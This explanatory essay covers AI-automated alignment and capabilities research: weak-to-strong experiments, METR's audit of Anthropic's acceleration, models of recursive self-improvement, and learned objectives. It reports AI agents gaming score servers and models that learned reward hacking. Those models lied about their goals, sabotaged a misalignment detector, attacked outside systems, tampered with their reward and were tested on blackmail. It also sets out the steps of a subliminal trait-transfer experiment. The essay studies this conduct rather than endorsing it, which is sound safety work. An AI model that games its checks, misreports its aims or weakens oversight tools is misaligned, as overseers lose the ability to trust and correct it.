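The problem in the first test was how a weak model could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the set-up. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. If the larger model does no better than its teacher, the method scores 0. If it does as well as it would have with correct labels, the method scores 1:

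score = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels (both percentages are invented). A score of 0.23 would then mean the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

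Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a server that would score any attempt, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the agents' ideas were simple and a few were odd. In one method, the agents checked whether examples that the larger model represented similarly internally had the same label. A label that differed from those of similar examples was probably a mistake. The agents combined this check with three other signals, trained only on the better half of the examples, and scored 0.75. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they could still understand all the agents' ideas, and that checking them took far less time than inventing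 them would have.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage over the two researchers. The researchers worked about 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days, while the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the server that held the final test. The agents could therefore use test scores to choose among methods, so the best method's score will include some luck. That method still worked fairly well on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding.

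When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method behind the 97% may never have been tried in production.

The agents also cheated. Some found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging, or worked out correct answers from how the score changed between submissions. The researchers disqualified these entries. They hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing tests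 that agents can't exploit.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader study of ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each one, Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model and tested it. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. They also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

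Anthropic rejected any method that damaged a set of general abilities, and it forbade Claude to train its own alignment directly into the other model. A monitoring agent read each plan before execution. These measures blocked the most obvious way an assistant could pass on its character, although a model can also pass on traits through training data that looks harmless.

The study included 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The best methods were also much closer than the averages, with Claude's best method on deception doing only 20% better than the best human one. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

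One part of the study comes close to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but real alignment training has to address many more problems than these benchmarks cover, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

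Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the study and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, though later models may not.

### Research without a score

Anthropic called the weak-to-strong project its first demonstration of Claude running an "open-ended" research project from end to end. The Claude agents designed every experiment, but Anthropic had chosen the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most research questions lack.

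*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on each question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

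The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half its model budget unused. Both also broke the conference's length limits, despite explicit instructions.

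Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may well do better.

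Feedback is a more likely explanation than money for the difference from the weak-to-strong project. Agents in that project could submit an idea and find out at once whether it had helped. Without a server to provide that feedback, the agents in this study couldn't recognise that they had not answered the question. The weak-to-strong project cost six times as much as one agent's model budget here, but these agents didn't spend all of their budget.

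Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from flashes of insight, and that Claude is good at this kind of work. If so, models could greatly speed up the field while people still supply most of the judgement. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that past attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had produced minor improvements and no big creative leaps. His view is compatible with Anthropic's if minor improvements can add up to substantial progress.

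### Who sets the goals

In these accounts people set the goals at the top, and the models set more and more of the smaller ones underneath:

| Level of the work | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|
| Research priorities, and whether to scale up, pause or release | People |
| Which problem a project tackles, and what counts as success | People in the alignment experiments; models share the decision in everyday coding |
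| Which experiments to run | People in most work; agents in some projects |
| How to carry out a step | Mostly the model |

Anthropic has measured who makes the lower-level decisions in Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, which cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made the other 30% or so, including a few about when the job was finished. People made only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

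What the two companies say about who sets the research agenda agrees with Sarma and colleagues, who knew of no disclosed system that sets its own. Among the figures they found missing is how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI systems proposed. This would be worth knowing because managers may believe they set the direction when they are choosing from a list that a model drew up.

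When Claude traced the crashing training jobs, it set itself smaller goals, such as ruling out one setting before trying the next. These goals all served the engineer's request and ended when the jobs ran again. They were task goals, and nothing either company describes seems to need a goal that outlasts the task. The agents that cheated in the alignment experiments had been told to raise a score, so their cheating doesn't show that they had such a goal.

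### What human-only development would keep, and what it would cost

A company could in principle go back to having people write all the code and run all the experiments. Whoever wrote each part of the system could then explain it. In Anthropic's account, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another regretted that people no longer ask each other for small favours, which used to keep them aware of one another's work.

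The time needed for review would also grow with the amount of code. If a colleague once needed an hour to review a day's worth of an engineer's code, reviewing eight times as much would take the whole working day. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before the company merges them. People who rely on that reviewer are relying on a model to check code that a model wrote.

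However, code that people wrote and reviewed wasn't especially safe. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its public website. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now. Human-only development also wouldn't guarantee a successor with no standing aims, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for the wrong thing whether a person or another model wrote the training code. But it would remove the assistant as a source of those aims, along with the difficulty of tracing them through work that nobody has read.

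A ban on design assistants would mostly slow the work down. The crash that took Claude two hours would again take days, and nobody would make the 800 fixes. Safety researchers would lose help too. Mint reports that in one week of July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. Going by those figures, a ban might hurt safety work at least as much as Anthropic's other AI research.

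Nobody has measured how much a company would lose by giving up its AI assistants, because no frontier company still works without them and could serve as a comparison. A company could also keep its assistants and merge only as much code as its people can read, which would preserve most of their understanding but lose much of the speed. Either policy would be hard to keep up if competitors didn't do the same. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, that would mainly change which company was in front, and the same is presumably true if one slowed down to read its own code.

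## How fast the loop runs: METR's 2026 audit of Anthropic and the arithmetic of self-improvement

A company deciding whether to slow down, and anyone who wants to make it slow down, needs to know how much its AI assistants speed up its work. Until late 2026 the public had only the companies' own figures. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings from 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the gain. Whether the process will keep speeding itself up is a separate question, which depends on how quickly research gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

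### What the auditors saw and what they could print

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary of the data, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, code counts, internal surveys and figures for spending on AI agents, and let it interview about 15 key staff. In a small number of cases, Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

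The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers that something was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

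The second reason is valid, since a list of what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone doing that research. But outsiders can examine only one part of the argument, the test scores, and must take METR's word that the hidden parts support the same conclusion.

### Two years of progress in one

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

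METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is less precise. METR estimates a speedup of about 2 times on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

Part of the change can't be seen from outside Anthropic because its newest models aren't for sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic told METR about three of them, under the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR attributes its higher figure to including the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

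The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord says, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over one year, the difference between METR's 1.9 and Ord's 1.4 is half a year of progress at the old rate, so a single jump of that size would explain all of it.

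Later models should settle this, since progress after a one-off jump should return to the old slope. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which seems to count against Ord's reading but isn't decisive. A straight line fitted through a single step can get steeper for a while as points are added after the step, before it flattens out. METR also had private records of training compute, which Ord did not. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were the only part Anthropic let it publish.

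Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's speedup is smaller when its models are compared with rival companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this may mean that Anthropic was catching up from an unusually slow start, or that its models were less closely fitted to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check some of this, expecting to undermine the result. According to Rodriguez, he ended up convinced by it.

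The index also covers mostly tasks that are easy to grade, which METR lists among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment illustrates how much such tasks leave out, because its agents did all the engineering for two research papers and then failed to answer the research question. METR also gives reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

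### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could still have grown at a steady rate. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and its models climb the index by the same amount each year as a result. For compute to bend that line upward, it would have to start growing faster than before, and METR says it saw no speedup that could account for the bend.

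That leaves hiring, new data, research breakthroughs and AI help. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and the first three may well have started the acceleration, but they don't explain as well why it continued. The timing fits AI help better, since scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without supervision. METR's best guess is that about 80% of today's speed-up comes from AI, though it is very uncertain about the number.

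In round figures, if Anthropic's old pace was 1.0 and its present pace is 2.0, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI raises that pace by two-thirds.

Staff at Anthropic report far larger effects. In informal polls on the company's chat system, people using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average was about half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up soon take up most of the total time.

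Faster coding and research work lead to smaller gains in output and progress, according to two estimates. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. He calculated that each researcher's effective output has more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and nobody else checked his mathematics. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if researchers worked four times as fast.

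We can use that second estimate to see how far apart the evidence really is. Assume, for simplicity, that progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed. The pair (4, 1.75) gives a power of about 0.4, since 4^0.4 is roughly 1.75:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Source of the figure | Implied speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Kwa's lower bound | 1.3 times |
| 3.5 times | Worked back from METR's estimates | 1.7 times |
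| 4 times | Redwood Research's example | 1.75 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff polls | 2.7 times |

So even the 12-fold answer, taken at face value, implies a number inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. That figure is also for the newest model in October, which had only just begun to help. Redwood Research did not believe the 4-fold figure when it wrote about it, and guessed that labour had sped up about 1.55 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. He has since said he was seriously wrong.

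### What Anthropic had reported before

Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI counts as having "dramatically" accelerated research once one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

In May 2026 METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion that it was far from such danger. The staff survey was weak evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, based on other evidence such as METR's own tests.

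METR's November findings roughly match the possibility that Anthropic had overlooked in February. People still direct the work, and METR's interviewees said the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance and much less from AI working alone. McCandlish likewise takes the report to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

Anthropic's public risk report for August said the speed-up from AI was considerable but below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic did not report a doubling later either. Mowshowitz recalls that its September system card for Claude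 Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

Readers will probably not take "less than 2" to mean 1.97. METR suggested "roughly two" instead, and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

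The dispute is partly about whether the threshold applies to progress from every cause, which METR's factor of 2 measures, or only to AI's contribution. If AI supplies 80% of the speed-up, its contribution alone gives a factor nearer 1.8. The measurement uncertainty is much larger than this difference, and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below 2. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since settled the matter by saying in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. The filing cites both the present pace and what the company expects of its next models.

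### A model of the loop

A company that has doubled its speed once might stay at the new speed, gradually slow back down, or double again. Economists' models of research can help us think about which will happen. The simplest model has three ingredients.

S is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful research a fixed set of chips can do when running it. R is the total research done so far, by people and machines together. The return to research effort, r, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once, so S is proportional to R^r.

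Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the rate at which research gets done is proportional to S. Better software means more research per month, which means better software. But ideas also get harder to find. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and r determines which wins:

1. To double S, the total R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 0.8, that factor is about 2.4. If r is 1.25, it is about 1.7.

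2. Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.

3. The software is now twice as good, so the research gets done twice as fast.

4. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months, the next few go like this:

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First five doublings (months) | Total |
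|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 43.7 months |
| 1 | The same time | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 23.2 months |

When r is below 1, the loop keeps slowing down but still helps a lot. With r at 0.8, the second doubling would take more than 14 months if research effort stayed constant, but the loop cuts that to about 7. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as it is for a steadily advancing technology anyway.

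When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so the doubling times add up to a finite number. For r = 1.25 the sum is 6 / (1 − 0.87), or just over 46 months if we keep more decimal places. In the model, software quality therefore becomes infinite before the end of the fourth year.

Software can't improve without limit. After 20 doublings, which the model reaches in month 43 or 44, the software would be a million times better than at the start, and the next doubling would take 11 days. Training any AI model takes some minimum amount of computation, so S has a ceiling, and r should fall as S gets near it. Training time limits progress much sooner. In the model, the sixth doubling starts less than two years in and takes only three months. If a doubling requires training a new frontier model from scratch, and that takes three months, progress can't speed up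 beyond this point, however good the software is. This is a soft limit, because some improvements, such as a better way to run an existing AI model, don't need a new training run. If r really is 1.25, the 46 months are best read as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to limit progress within a few years at most.

### What happens if the chips don't multiply

The model also assumes that research needs only researchers, but experiments also need computing power. ASI-ARCH's experiments did, even though they used tiny networks.

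A common way to include this is to give AI labour only partial influence. Suppose the rate of research grows as S^a, where a is 1 if only labour matters and 0 if only the number of chips matters. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. For r = 1.25 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long (2^0.3), so progress slows, although the same r gave an explosion before. At this r, the doublings keep getting shorter only if a is above 0.8.

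Nobody knows the value of *a* very well. Better software may raise *a* by letting researchers learn as much from a smaller experiment, while flaws that appear only in very large models lower it. The number of chips isn't fixed at present either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. More chips keep the loop going, but factories and power stations take years to build, so they can't keep up with doublings measured in weeks.

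METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

We can't infer r from METR's factor of 2. If Claude stopped improving as a research assistant tomorrow, Anthropic might still work at twice its old pace for some time, without any feedback, because its staff have a better tool. A graph of its progress would then bend once and continue as a straight line, whereas with a self-reinforcing loop the line would keep bending. So far the public has seen a single bend, about a year long.

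Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for a strong loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued from how past research effort has improved algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. They thought the main obstacles were the length of training runs and the cost of experiments, and that developers could find ways around both. METR's findings fit this view but don't test it, because the argument is about what happens when AI does all the research and the number of chips stops growing. People still do part of the research at Anthropic, and the number of chips is still growing.

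The writer Ramez Naam holds that the loop is five to ten times too weak to run away, which may be compatible with METR's findings. One way to put his claim into the model is to set r at 1, so that a self-sustaining loop needs research speed to double whenever software quality doubles. If the feedback is five times too weak, so that a is 0.2, research speed rises by only 2^0.2, or about 15%, with each doubling of software quality. METR estimates that AI has raised Anthropic's pace by about two-thirds. At 15% per doubling, that would take between three and four doublings, or rather more if we allow for research getting harder. That many in a year or so isn't absurd. If the feedback is ten times too weak, it would take more than seven, which is harder to believe. METR's data are therefore some evidence against the upper end of Naam's range, but little against the lower end. A clear rise in the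 speedup above a factor of 2 over the next year would be much stronger evidence against his claim.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because he thinks models help make better models, but friction reduces the gain in every round. The interviews at Anthropic support his view of the present, since they describe people getting a great deal of help but still doing the most important steps themselves. One researcher told METR that promising directions turned up because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", which is useful but also wasteful. METR did not find enough friction to stop the acceleration within a year. Lambert's position still holds if the losses grow as the easier jobs run out, but nobody has data on that yet.

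The index may be a poor guide here in any case. Model 2, which Anthropic built for its own use, scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, a gap that Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to be about a month of progress. He suspects the score is too low because Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal research tool a broad set of general skills. If so, S, which is quality *as a researcher*, could rise quickly while the index hardly moved. The index could also rise while S stayed flat, since a model may improve on gradable tests without getting better at choosing experiments.

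Some people have drawn much stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Both may have good reasons beyond the published scores. The scores alone suggest that progress has sped up, but they don't show whether it will keep accelerating.

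### Nothing in the equations about goals

S, R, r and a describe what the software can do, how much research has gone in and how much it yields. None of them represents the software's goals. The research effort could come from AlphaEvolve's controlling program or from a model with lifelong ambitions, and the curve would be the same if their research were equally good.

A standing goal of the system's own would affect the curve only by changing how much useful work the system does. Suppose an assistant spends 10% of its effort on its own project. Research then goes at 0.9 times the speed, and every doubling takes 1.11 times as long. Each doubling still takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so a loop that would have accelerated still accelerates, but it takes about 11% longer to reach each level. A goal of self-improvement would not make a slowing loop accelerate unless it made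 the system better at research.

Good's argument likewise required only skill at design. Seed AI was supposed to preserve a goal as it improved itself, but speed turns out not to require one. Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace with assistants that mostly answer requests. This is reassuring in one way, because the company didn't have to build a machine with goals of its own. But it also means that keeping goals out of a design assistant would not, by itself, keep the process slow enough to supervise.

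### Less time to check each generation

If AI capabilities start advancing twice as fast, safety research doesn't automatically speed up to match. Suppose a company needs 12 months of safety research to understand a given generation of models, and AI makes that research 1.5 times as fast, so it takes 8 months. In those 8 months, capabilities advance as much as they used to in 16, so the safety team finishes further behind than it would have before AI sped up either kind of work.

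Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4 while METR's audit was under way. METR's verdict covered the models the company had on 15 July, but it came out 16 weeks later, when the company had newer ones. A threshold based on the pace of progress also triggers late, after much of what it warns about has already happened, because it takes several models to measure the pace. The scores began to climb faster around October 2025, and METR's finding that the pace had doubled became public 13 months later. By then Anthropic had made progress that would have taken roughly two years at the earlier pace.

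Outsiders also see less of the process than they used to. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at AI research for internal use. Models 2 to 4 are early examples of this practice. A regulator who tested only the models on sale would have missed the ones that did most to raise METR's estimate.

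Measuring more often would help, as would measuring inputs that change early, such as how many research tasks agents finish unaided. But gaining more time requires a slower pace. In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for this in automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal to the whole industry on 12 September, about a month into METR's assessment. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not.

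Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but it has not agreed to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads the October listing documents, the company's central business plan is to "close the loop", and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. McCandlish has promised new security measures and a report on where the company stands against its safety policy. Rodriguez says the filing that declares the company's own threshold crossed commits Anthropic only to evaluating the implications.

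## When aims spread beyond the task or into the successor

A design assistant's goals could affect what the loop produces, even if they don't affect how fast it runs. Developers choose some of a model's standing aims, such as protecting private data. Training can also produce aims that nobody chose, even if no engineer makes an obvious mistake.

### Aims that nobody wrote down

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how training could give a network an objective that no programmer wrote. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights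 that score well. The network it produces usually isn't one, but if planning helps with the training tasks, the algorithm may settle on weights that make the network plan. The network then has its own objective, one that happened to produce good scores in training.

Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. It trains on 1,000 mazes, all with red doors, and gets a point for each door it reaches. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red would both score 1,000, so training doesn't favor either. The developers then try 100 new mazes with blue doors and a red object in a different corner. The door-seeker scores 100, while the red-seeker scores 0, even though it navigates just as well and reaches the red object every time.

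The most worrying case in the paper is a network that understands the training objective but pursues it only to achieve a different objective of its own. It would score well throughout training and might behave differently afterwards. A network would have reason to do this only if its own objective extended beyond the current task.

All this is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, though they admit this is uncertain. Observing a network's behaviour can't settle whether it has one because, as Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function.

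### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which a model seemed to pick up unwanted aims. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. IBTimes UK reports in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* that the tasks came from environments Anthropic uses to develop Claude.

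The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores rose sharply on all of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' values. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, and it planned a plausible lie about wanting to help people. According to IBTimes UK's headline, the model hid dangerous intent 70% of the time, though that figure means little without the questions that produced it.

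In a result directly relevant to design assistants, the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself.

After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming. *Inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to say that cheating is allowed, worked much better. The model still cheats, but it largely stops behaving badly elsewhere. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misalignment. Rewarding a model for forbidden cheating probably also teaches it to break rules in general, and permitting the cheating avoids this. Anthropic says it now uses the method in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to catch.

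Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment independently with Meta's Llama 3.3 model. They gave the model 103 programming problems with tests altered so that an honest solution would fail, and told it about two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations that another model led and graded. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Cheating models trained without any remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompting also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

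The remedy doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. How far cheating spreads to other misbehaviour also varies. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, while a cheating version of o3-mini sabotaged oversight more often than before.

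### How far a wish for high scores reaches

Christiano suspects that present training methods produce models that want high scores, and a later experiment at Anthropic supports him. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. They wanted to see what ordinary training might produce if a company did not try hard to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside companies to steal an answer key, even after describing the target as real. The model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

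Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned whenever a test had no clear grader and no high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current attempt.

An aim of getting high scores that appears in every graded task fits the definition of a standing aim, but it can be limited to the task at hand. Hacker-Opus was aiming for a good score on its current attempt, which a successor's later behaviour could not affect. As a design assistant, it would cheat to raise the score for its work and might well damage the successor by doing so, but it would have no reason to give the successor its own preferences. The 2025 model, which weakened a tool for detecting misalignment, is harder to classify. It may have been protecting an aim that it expected to have later, or it may have generalised from cheating to playing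 a villain.

### A trait that travels through numbers

A trait can reach a successor even if no model is trying to pass it on. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a case from OpenAI. To give ChatGPT more personality, the company built a model that scored answers on how well they fit a "Nerdy" persona. This evaluator happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training mentioned them more. OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to fine-tune new models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

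Anybody reading that training data could have seen the goblins. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that contain no mention of it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For wolves it went like this:

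1. An instruction tells one copy of the model that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time. This copy is the teacher.

2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.

3. A filter throws out any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them. The researchers keep 10,000 replies.

4. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those replies. The student never sees the instruction about wolves.

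5. They ask the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each, and count the answers that mention wolves.

Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. In the best setting with its usual instructions, the student did so in 50.4%.

### Why the two models need the same base

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Their theorem explains why, and a model with two weights is enough to illustrate it.

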